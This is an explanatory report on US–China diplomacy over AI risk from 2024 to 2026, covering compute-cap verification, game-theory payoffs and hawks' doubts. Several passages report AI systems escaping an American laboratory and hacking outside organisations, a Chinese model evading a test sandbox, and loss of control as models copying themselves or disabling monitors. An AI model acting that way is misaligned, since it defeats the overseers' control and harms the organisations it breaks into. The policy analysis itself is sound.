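# China hawks' skepticism of verifiable US–China agreements on AI risk

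## What would a US–China agreement on AI limits contain, and who doubts it?

The US and Chinese governments have talked on and off since 2024 about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. A larger question is whether they could agree to limit the most capable AI systems, and whether each could tell if the other was complying. In American politics, much of the doubt comes from China hawks, who see the Chinese government as a strategic adversary that the United States should outcompete and constrain. Safety advocates, whose first concern is catastrophe from AI itself, provide much of the support. Some safety advocates are also hawkish on China, and some hawks would accept an AI agreement on the right terms.

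The systems in question are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People worry about them for two easily confused reasons. One is misuse, in which a terrorist or criminal gets hold of a capable model and it does what that person wants. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. A government worried only about misuse has a reason to keep models away from outsiders, but one worried about loss of control also has a reason to want limits on its own developers and its rival's.

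Proposals for hard limits usually run through compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, because chips are physical objects and someone can count them. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total in FLOP, which is a product of four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

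A developer that ran 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would use roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a quarter of the chips, it would reach the same total in 360 days. A limit on the compute used in a training run is therefore different from a limit on the number of chips in one place, and an inspector who has counted the chips still has to find out how they were used over the year.

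Verification is the means by which each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Instead of relying on a foreign minister's assurance, the parties could use inspectors in data centers or a tamper-proof log of what a cluster of chips has run.

### From a hotline to a compute cap

Possible agreements range from very light to very heavy. In rough order of how much they constrain:

| Agreement | What each government promises | What it must reveal |
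|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | To warn the other of serious AI incidents | That an incident happened, plus whatever detail it chooses to add |
| Statement of principle | To respect a norm, such as human control over nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Shared testing standards | To test frontier models in comparable ways before release | Its test methods and, in stronger versions, the results |
| Pacing | To slow or stage frontier development so that safety work can keep up | What its developers are training, how capable it is and when they plan to release it |
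| Compute cap | To keep training runs, or the chips gathered in one place, under a ceiling | Where its AI chips are, how many it has and what they run |

Stronger commitments do not always require more disclosure. A statement of principle constrains behavior more than a hotline does, at least on paper, but a government can sign one without disclosing anything, so nobody can check whether it complies.

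The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to build an AI hotline, but two months later their public statements did not say who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites, argued that without shared criteria one government could misread a technical failure as an attack. A commentary from the Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian, which appeared in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?"), called for rules on which events a government must report, how fast, with what information, and what follows if it fails to. Such rules would make the hotline a reporting duty, requiring each government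 to disclose failures inside its own laboratories on a timetable it had not chosen.

Secrecy would probably limit any shared testing standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November 2026 that the US side expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). General practices are easy to exchange, but the tests that matter most to a security service are harder to share. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of frontier models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that a public threshold could expose how the United States attacks and defends computer networks. The same briefing notes that the US nuclear security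 agency and the national laboratories have tested the models of Anthropic, an American AI company, for nuclear proliferation risk in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. American officials are unlikely to pass any of this to Chinese counterparts, so a shared standard would have to start with less sensitive material. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly expects limited exchanges of technical information that give away no sensitive details.

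Chinese experts also have reservations. The newsletter aisafetychina collected four Chinese assessments from May 2026 in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In one, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposes that the two sides trade evaluation methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept a passive role in review frameworks that the United States defines alone. In another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow exchanges on safety evaluation, terminology and incident communication. None of the four, as the newsletter summarizes them, includes a call for pacing or a compute cap.

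The official American agenda does not include those either. ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue about model testing and serious incidents, with no commitment to slow AI development. Pacing agreements and compute caps are therefore, for now, proposals from outside government. A pacing agreement might require developers to pause at an agreed level of capability until their models pass certain tests. To check compliance, each government would need to know what the other's laboratories were developing, including models that nobody outside had seen. Checking a compute cap would instead mean inspecting hardware, which is easier, but each government would have to give a military rival access to its data centers, or at least to an inventory of them.

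Most hawks appear willing to accept the hotline. Each further step is more disputed, partly because of the disclosure involved and partly because of the damage a broken promise would do. The United States would lose very little if Chinese officials never answered the hotline. But if American developers stayed under a compute cap while Chinese developers secretly exceeded it, the United States might give away its lead and not find out until the stronger Chinese model appeared.

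### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue lapsed with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames its staffing, because generalist diplomats ran it and no institution with technical knowledge of frontier models, or authority over them, had a stake in continuing it.

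Formal contact resumed after President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Washington issued no matching statement at first, but Bessent said the purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That agenda addresses misuse and would not limit what either country's own developers build. aisafetychina reported at the time that Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

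The first session took place just before the Washington summit in September, as part of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, the officials who handle tariffs, led it in New York, according to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV carried in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* ("Commerce Ministry: China and the US held a first dialogue on AI").

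Expectations for the summit were low. On 24 September, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House that day, however, Xi publicly urged safeguards and human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), the summit closed without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

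Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet listing two results. The governments would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to systems beyond human ability.) Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would warrant using the channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave substantially the same account as the White House, reporting a dialogue, a next round in November and an incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, but cited analysts who valued the working groups the summit created.

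What happened to the November round is unclear. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the China–US AI dialogue mechanism first meet?"). In the 10 November speech Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue.

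Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told NBC afterward that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026), which relayed the interview, also quoted Trump the same day as refusing to allow strong regulation of AI. The next day, Bessent described a more definite result, an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI.

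None of this establishes that the dialogue met. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, carried a caption that still listed the next round for November. By early December, no public report of a session or a cancellation seems to have appeared. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have treated the leaders' hour together in Shenzhen as a substitute for the round. Either way, the November round has produced no published text, no testing standard and no definition of an incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

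Measured against the table, two and a half years of diplomacy have produced an undefined hotline, some statements of principle and an American expectation of exchanges on testing. Asia Society predicts a loose set of technical channels and confidence-building measures over the next year or two, rather than a single treaty. Its briefing expects the early agenda to include cybersecurity and biological misuse, and loss of control only in the most optimistic case. It bases this forecast much more on a gap in expertise within both governments than on Chinese bad faith. The people who understand frontier models lack authority, and the officials in charge cannot evaluate the models. A hawk could accept all this and still think it beside the point, since a better-organized Chinese government might just be better at cheating.

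### Who doubts it

Some hawks reject any limit on American AI. They regard the American lead as the main protection against dangerous AI, so they think a rule that slows American developers would make the country less safe even if China obeyed it too. Bessent made part of this argument after Shenzhen when he said that US laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also runs the dialogue, so the view is plainly compatible with a hotline, but it is hard to reconcile with a compute cap.

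Other hawks would consider a deal, but later and from a stronger position. They would first tighten export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, until Beijing had more reason to bargain. The US did something a little like this in November, when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. But the resemblance may be superficial, because in the remarks AsiaOne carried, Bessent defended both the restrictions and the talks without presenting the restrictions as a way to win an agreement on AI limits.

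Safety advocates who favor an agreement want talks on pacing AI development now. They argue that if loss of control threatens both countries, each government has a selfish reason to slow down provided the other does, and that inspection can substitute for trust. They and the hawks who want pressure first may agree that a deal needs strong verification, but they disagree about timing. That dispute depends largely on how soon dangerous systems arrive, because years of pressure could produce excellent terms too late, after the technology had already escaped control.

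There is also a hawkish case for talks that set no limits on AI. In July 2026, former US officials argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's AI advances, risks and vulnerabilities (reported in Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can presumably make the same argument for learning about US AI.

These divisions do not closely follow party lines. After the Beijing summit, Semafor reported three senators' views on the planned dialogue. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who once worked at the State Department, was "not opposed" but wanted to see details first. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, backed the talks and hoped for "some kind of international agreement" on the parameters, arguing that AI threatens Chinese culture as much as American. The most hawkish of the three was another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal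 of Connecticut, who objected to the dialogue itself before anyone had proposed a limit. He said, "I'm not sure that China is a trustworthy partner," and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

Three senators are a small sample, and Lankford, who was supporting a president of his own party, might have been less receptive to the same proposal from a Democratic president. Still, Kim and Blumenthal belong to the same party and were judging the same plan, and they differed in how willing they were to deal with Beijing at all.

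## Do the two governments share an interest in keeping AI under control?

Safety advocates who answer yes argue that loss of control differs from most military dangers. A missile harms the country it is fired at, but if an AI system escapes its developers, spreads across networks and cannot be shut down, the damage does not depend much on who trained it. A Chinese official who cares nothing for Americans therefore has a reason to want American laboratories to be careful, and an American official has the same reason to worry about Chinese ones. On this view, a government that agrees to slow down serves its own interest, because it gives up some speed in return for a smaller chance that someone else's accident wrecks its country.

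Shortly before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, applied this argument to the Chinese Communist Party. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the Party's core interest is staying in power, and that an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. Party leaders probably believe they control Chinese developers, the center argues, so the accident they fear most is an American company, under pressure from competitors and investors, rushing to release a model it cannot control. If so, self-interest on each side is enough for talks on pacing, even before the two governments trust each other.

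The center is guessing at what Party leaders fear, and its wording admits as much, but some official Chinese writing fits the guess. After AI systems escaped from an American laboratory in July, Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI that may get out of control?"), described loss of control as a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach to regulation. The commentary ran on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). (Chen may have had American hackers in mind as much as runaway software.)

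This version of the argument is weaker than it seems, though. If Beijing expects the accident to happen in America, it should most want American laboratories to slow down while Chinese ones carry on. It would accept limits on its own developers only in exchange for American limits, or if it came to doubt those developers too. It may have reason to doubt them. The Straits Times reported that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

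### How the size of the danger changes the game

To illustrate the disagreement with a simple game, suppose each government can either hold back or race. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gains 4 points of advantage and the other loses 4. If both race, the advantages cancel out. Racing also risks a catastrophe in which each country loses 100 points, whoever causes it.

Someone who thinks the risk is small might put it at 1 percent if one country races and 2 percent if both do, which takes 1 or 2 points off everybody's average result. The payoffs are then as follows, with the American one first in each pair:

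| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by racing. It gets 3 rather than 0 if China holds back, and −2 rather than −5 if China races. The same is true for China. So both race and end up with −2, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

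A more worried person might put the risk at 6 percent if one country races and 9 percent if both do. With everything else unchanged, the payoffs become:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| **US races** | −2, −10 | −9, −9 |

Now a government that expects the other to hold back should hold back too, because 0 is better than −2. If it expects the other to race, it should race, because −9 is better than −10. This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan, but each will run off after a hare if they suspect the others will.

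With these numbers, the first game turns into the second when the chance that a lone racer causes the catastrophe passes 4 percent. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.4 percent. Two analysts who agree completely about the character of the Chinese government could still disagree about whether a deal is possible, because one thinks loss of control is more likely, or more harmful, than the other does.

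Verification matters in both games, but for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by cheating even on a partner it knows to be honest, so inspections have to deter cheating. If the partner detects a violation and starts racing soon enough to wipe out the cheater's whole gain, the cheater gets −2 instead of 3, and cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 60 percent. In the stag hunt, neither government wants to cheat on an honest partner, so inspections only have to reassure each that the other is holding back. The United States should hold back if it thinks the chance that China is doing so is greater than one-third. An inspection system that misses too many violations to deter cheating in the prisoner's dilemma could therefore still provide enough reassurance in the stag hunt.

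That one-third depends heavily on the penalty for falling behind. If the penalty is 10 points instead of 4, the game is still a stag hunt, but the confidence required rises to 78 percent. Bessent seems to reason along these lines. On 8 September he said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Racing is the best response to a racing rival in both tables, so the first remark does not show which game Bessent has in mind. The Center for American Progress read it hopefully, as leaving room for a change of mind if China cooperated. The second remark is less encouraging because it implies an almost unlimited penalty for falling behind.

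Holding back could also be the better choice even against a rival who raced, for example if the risk were 6 percent with one racer and 12 percent with two. Nobody would then need an agreement. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a recommendation that depends on this logic in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He wants each government to make its own models safer for its own security, whatever the other does, because binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. The logic is plausible for testing and safeguards, which take away fairly little of a developer's lead. It is much less plausible for slowing down, where the difficulty is how much a country would lose by doing it alone.

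The worst case for safety advocates is that the two governments see the payoffs differently. If Washington believed the second table and Beijing the first, China would race no matter what the United States did, and unverified American restraint would give China an advantage. So it matters a good deal what people in each country believe.

### How worried are the Americans?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organizations, and both companies paused training on new models until they had strengthened their safeguards. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Both companies later endorsed the letter.

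The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found their wording careful and slightly vague. They explained that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, but people who would gladly slow down if everyone else did are in a stag hunt, where the obstacle is that they can't be sure the others will slow down too.

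By September the warnings were blunter. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The second table probably applies to anyone who shares that estimate. Amodei called for slower development and OpenAI's chief executive agreed, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought the danger exaggerated, according to Fang Shimin (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great is the danger of AI, really?").

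Some critics doubt that the laboratories' warnings are sincere. Axios quoted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. According to Fang, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped models broke into, compared the warnings to a lecture on global warming from someone who sells air conditioners. These are fair points about the companies, but they are weaker against individual researchers, who would be slowing down the work that pays them.

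Some members of Congress have started to ask for more than a hotline. On 23 September Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues urged President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on developing, testing and using frontier models. They wanted it to cover human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

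The administration has acted too, but mainly against misuse. In June it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public for a time (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). American fear of losing control of AI is strongest inside the laboratories, and the officials who would have to sign an agreement show little sign of it.

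### How worried are the Chinese?

In China, the top leader, Xi Jinping, has spoken most often about keeping AI under control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He urged human control of AI again at the White House in September, and in Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to maintain it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) covers that last request in one sentence, between online fraud and Taiwan.

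In his Shanghai speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, but he did not ask anyone to slow down. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) ("The dialectics of AI development and governance, through the metaphor of the swift horse") explained that development requires speed and depends on steadiness, and that a horse without reins might turn wild. An American safety advocate could agree with all of this and still want AI development to slow down for a while.

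In November, the official journal *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy, and that it contains no call to slow down. The warning is also a very small part of the essay, which deals mostly with unequal access to AI, slow and fragmented rule-making, and the export controls of "certain countries", which Qing Yuan blames for destroying the trust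 that joint risk assessment would need.

Chinese regulators took up the subject well before the July incidents. In September 2024, the country's internet regulator oversaw a safety framework that did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. An update a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. In May 2026, regulators required developers of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. They also said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reported that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

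These rules are good evidence that Chinese officials take the problem seriously, because bureaucracies rarely write detailed guidance about dangers they consider imaginary. But a developer can comply with all of them and still train larger models as quickly as it likes, so they offer little evidence that Beijing would accept a limit. Sheehan observes that four years of extensive Chinese AI regulation have not dramatically slowed innovation. That reflects well on the regulators, but it also means the regulations don't provide a precedent for pacing AI development.

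Several leading Chinese scientists go further than their government. The computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments, said in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Both help lead China's AI safety institute. These quotations come from MIRI, an American research group that compiled them to show that China wants to coordinate, so the selection favors that view. However, a Tsinghua University participant in unofficial expert talks gives a similar impression in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, reporting that the talks have covered loss of control and that many experts on both sides had similar worries.

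Other evidence suggests that the worry has not spread far. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking small groups of influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks in 2024 and again in 2026. The big change was in unemployment, which rose from sixth to second. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratory leaders talk cheerfully about AI that improves itself, a process that frightens many of their American counterparts. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement a very plain idea.

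Outsiders also have trouble telling how sincere the official concern is. In the United States, companies, researchers, courts and campaigners argue over AI policy in public. Wang (2026) points out in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* that Chinese experts can advise the government within permitted limits but cannot form independent centers of pressure. If Beijing signed an agreement and then lost interest in it, no Chinese campaign group could publicly criticize it for that. Wang adds that Beijing treats ideological control and regime security as central to "AI safety". This partly supports the Center for American Progress, since a Party that defines safety this way has reason to fear uncontrolled software, but the Party might also count a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen as a safety failure.

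The phrase "loss of control" is also ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. Li proposed one that an American safety advocate would recognize, in which a system fails to follow human objectives or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. But the glossary also applies the phrase more narrowly, to an agent that strays from its expected behavior with unpredictable physical results, and to the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons to terrorists, which Americans would call misuse.

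Bessent's stated aim is to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In a negotiation, Chinese officials could describe that as preventing "loss of control", and both governments could sign an agreement containing that phrase without either promising anything about AI that acts on its own. A useful agreement would have to describe the events it covers, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or disabling the systems that monitor it.

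### A shared danger and a willingness to be bound

Hawks can accept most of this and still expect no deal. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, accepts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the two countries share an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities, and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. But he doubts that Beijing would let itself be bound. He thinks the risk of falling further behind the United States drives Chinese AI policy far more than the danger of the models does. He put the gap, which Beijing thinks it can close, at eight months. In the terms of the tables, Beijing counts being left behind as a large loss and gives little weight to the catastrophe, so it might race even if it sincerely fears runaway AI.

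The Chinese evidence is consistent with this. Xi, the regulators and *Qiushi* have all acknowledged the danger, but none has offered to slow a Chinese laboratory because of it. Some of their statements may also serve as bargaining positions.

Safety advocates have two decent answers. The first is that loss of control differs from McGuire's example of a shared danger, a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. Each government can reduce the terrorist risk considerably by restricting access to its own best models, so that risk gives neither a strong reason to bargain. But nothing China does at home can stop an American system from escaping. The second answer is that Washington has shown the same reluctance. Trump has resisted strong regulation of AI and Bessent has ruled out a pause, so a Chinese analyst could make McGuire's argument about the United States. This does not make a deal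 more likely, but it suggests that the race between the two countries is as much an obstacle as the Chinese system of government.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem by not negotiating. They criticize McGuire for treating the dialogue as a step toward arms control, and propose instead that technical experts exchange methods for testing models and reducing specific risks. Red lines could come later, once the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust. McGuire's objection doesn't apply to their plan because it would bind neither government, but the plan also wouldn't change the pace of development.

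McGuire offers a historical reason for Beijing's attitude. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved "zero substantive results" on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 gave their leaders a visceral fear of catastrophe. Within about nine months, the two governments had signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In his account, Chinese leaders have had no similar experience.

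"Zero" is too strong. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each party inspect the others' stations. The two powers and Britain also stopped testing nuclear weapons from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Still, the history of the test ban supports McGuire. In August 1962 the Americans and British proposed banning tests everywhere except underground, and Moscow rejected the proposal. A year later, after the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow accepted much the same terms. The Soviet quarrel with China and public alarm about fallout also favored a ban, but the crisis very probably helped. It helped partly because a draft already existed, which is a reason to work out the details of an AI agreement before anyone is ready to sign one.

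The claim about China is weaker. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. Soviet officials then hinted at strikes on Chinese nuclear sites, and that October China's leaders left Beijing and put their forces on alert. China had come close to nuclear war, and it responded by holding border talks with Moscow and seeking better relations with Washington, but it did not agree to limits on its weapons. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, when it faced no such emergency. This history undercuts McGuire's explanation, but it doesn't support the hope that a frightening AI accident would lead Beijing to negotiate.

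The July incidents were a small test of that hope. Two months later the governments agreed to set up a hotline, as Washington and Moscow had in 1963, but they have agreed on nothing like the test ban. The incidents were also an American near miss. Helen Toner, who directs a security and technology center at Georgetown University, has argued that Americans can do a lot to influence China just by showing honestly what they are observing and how they are responding. The Center for American Progress accordingly proposed opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and letting the Chinese delegation ask questions. Chinese officials might still conclude, as Zhong Yan did in July, that the Americans ought to regulate their own companies.

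## Is Beijing using AI risk talks to slow American progress?

McGuire complains that Beijing would not accept limits. Some hawks suspect something worse, that Beijing is happy to discuss limits because the talks serve Chinese aims that have little to do with runaway AI. They mention three aims, often without distinguishing them: slowing the United States, which is ahead; getting American chips and technology; and writing the world's rules for AI while looking responsible.

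Each aim would call for a different American response. If Beijing wants to slow American laboratories, Washington can safely discuss almost anything except limits. If it wants chips, the obvious precaution is to keep export controls out of the talks, as McGuire recommends. If it mostly wants to look good, talking has little downside for Washington beyond some favorable publicity for China.

### Three motives and what they predict

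Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the slow-down argument most directly. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it is behind, both in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, and so gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. (They also expect it to cheat, which is a separate charge.)

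McGuire makes the second claim. He writes that the Chinese government has long sought an AI dialogue and sees it as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. Senator Blumenthal has a similar worry about stolen intellectual property. *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, by Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, raises the same fear about a different forum, the Board of Investment that the two governments announced in May. Harding wants Washington to presume against Chinese investment in sensitive fields, including AI, unless any risk is clearly manageable.

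The third claim is also in Dodge and Hochberg's article. They describe the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, as a chance for Beijing to pose as the architect of AI governance and shape the rules in its own favor. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote this part of the article and that they edited it.

A government can have all three motives at once and still be afraid of losing control of AI. But they lead to different expectations about how Beijing would behave:

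| Main Chinese aim | Offers to expect | Delegations to expect | Domestic rules to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the leader | Limits that bind American developers first or hardest | People who can judge what a limit would do to each side | Light enough for Chinese developers to keep their speed |
| Get chips and technology | Safety promises in return for looser export controls | Trade and foreign-policy officials | No particular pattern |
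| Shape rules and image | Broad principles and new Chinese-led bodies | Diplomats and senior politicians | Visible, and easy for other countries to copy |

### Geneva and the chips

The hawks' main evidence comes from the Geneva meeting of May 2024. McGuire says Washington sent leading technical experts who explained the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar account and adds that the two sides had expected different conversations.

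A participant in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts gives a fuller account in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. The Americans focused on misuse of AI, including possible misuse by China, and the Chinese on American restrictions on their AI industry. Some Americans complained privately afterward that the Chinese team was weighted toward diplomats and general policy officials and did not seriously engage with frontier risks. A few months later, Washington held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

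These accounts agree on what happened, so the hawks have their facts right. But the contrast between experts and diplomats is somewhat overstated. Policy officials also led the American delegation, and Asia Society's complaint about generalist diplomats applied to the whole dialogue. A delegation that hears its government accused of misusing AI will also tend to respond with a grievance, and export controls were Beijing's main grievance.

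Even so, Geneva is decent evidence for the second claim, because Chinese officials had a rare chance to question American specialists about frontier risks and spent much of it on chips. It is much weaker evidence for the first claim, because none of these accounts describes the Chinese delegation asking American laboratories to slow down.

The delegations of September 2026 are harder to interpret. Bloomberg reported that in July Chinese officials were still asking what the agenda was, partly to decide whom to send. The officials who handle tariffs ended up leading both sides, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also attended. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short report from the state news agency Xinhua published in China Daily, covers AI only in its last sentence, after several about trade. Washington also sent trade officials, which weakens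 the argument a hawk might make that Beijing sent them to bargain for chips.

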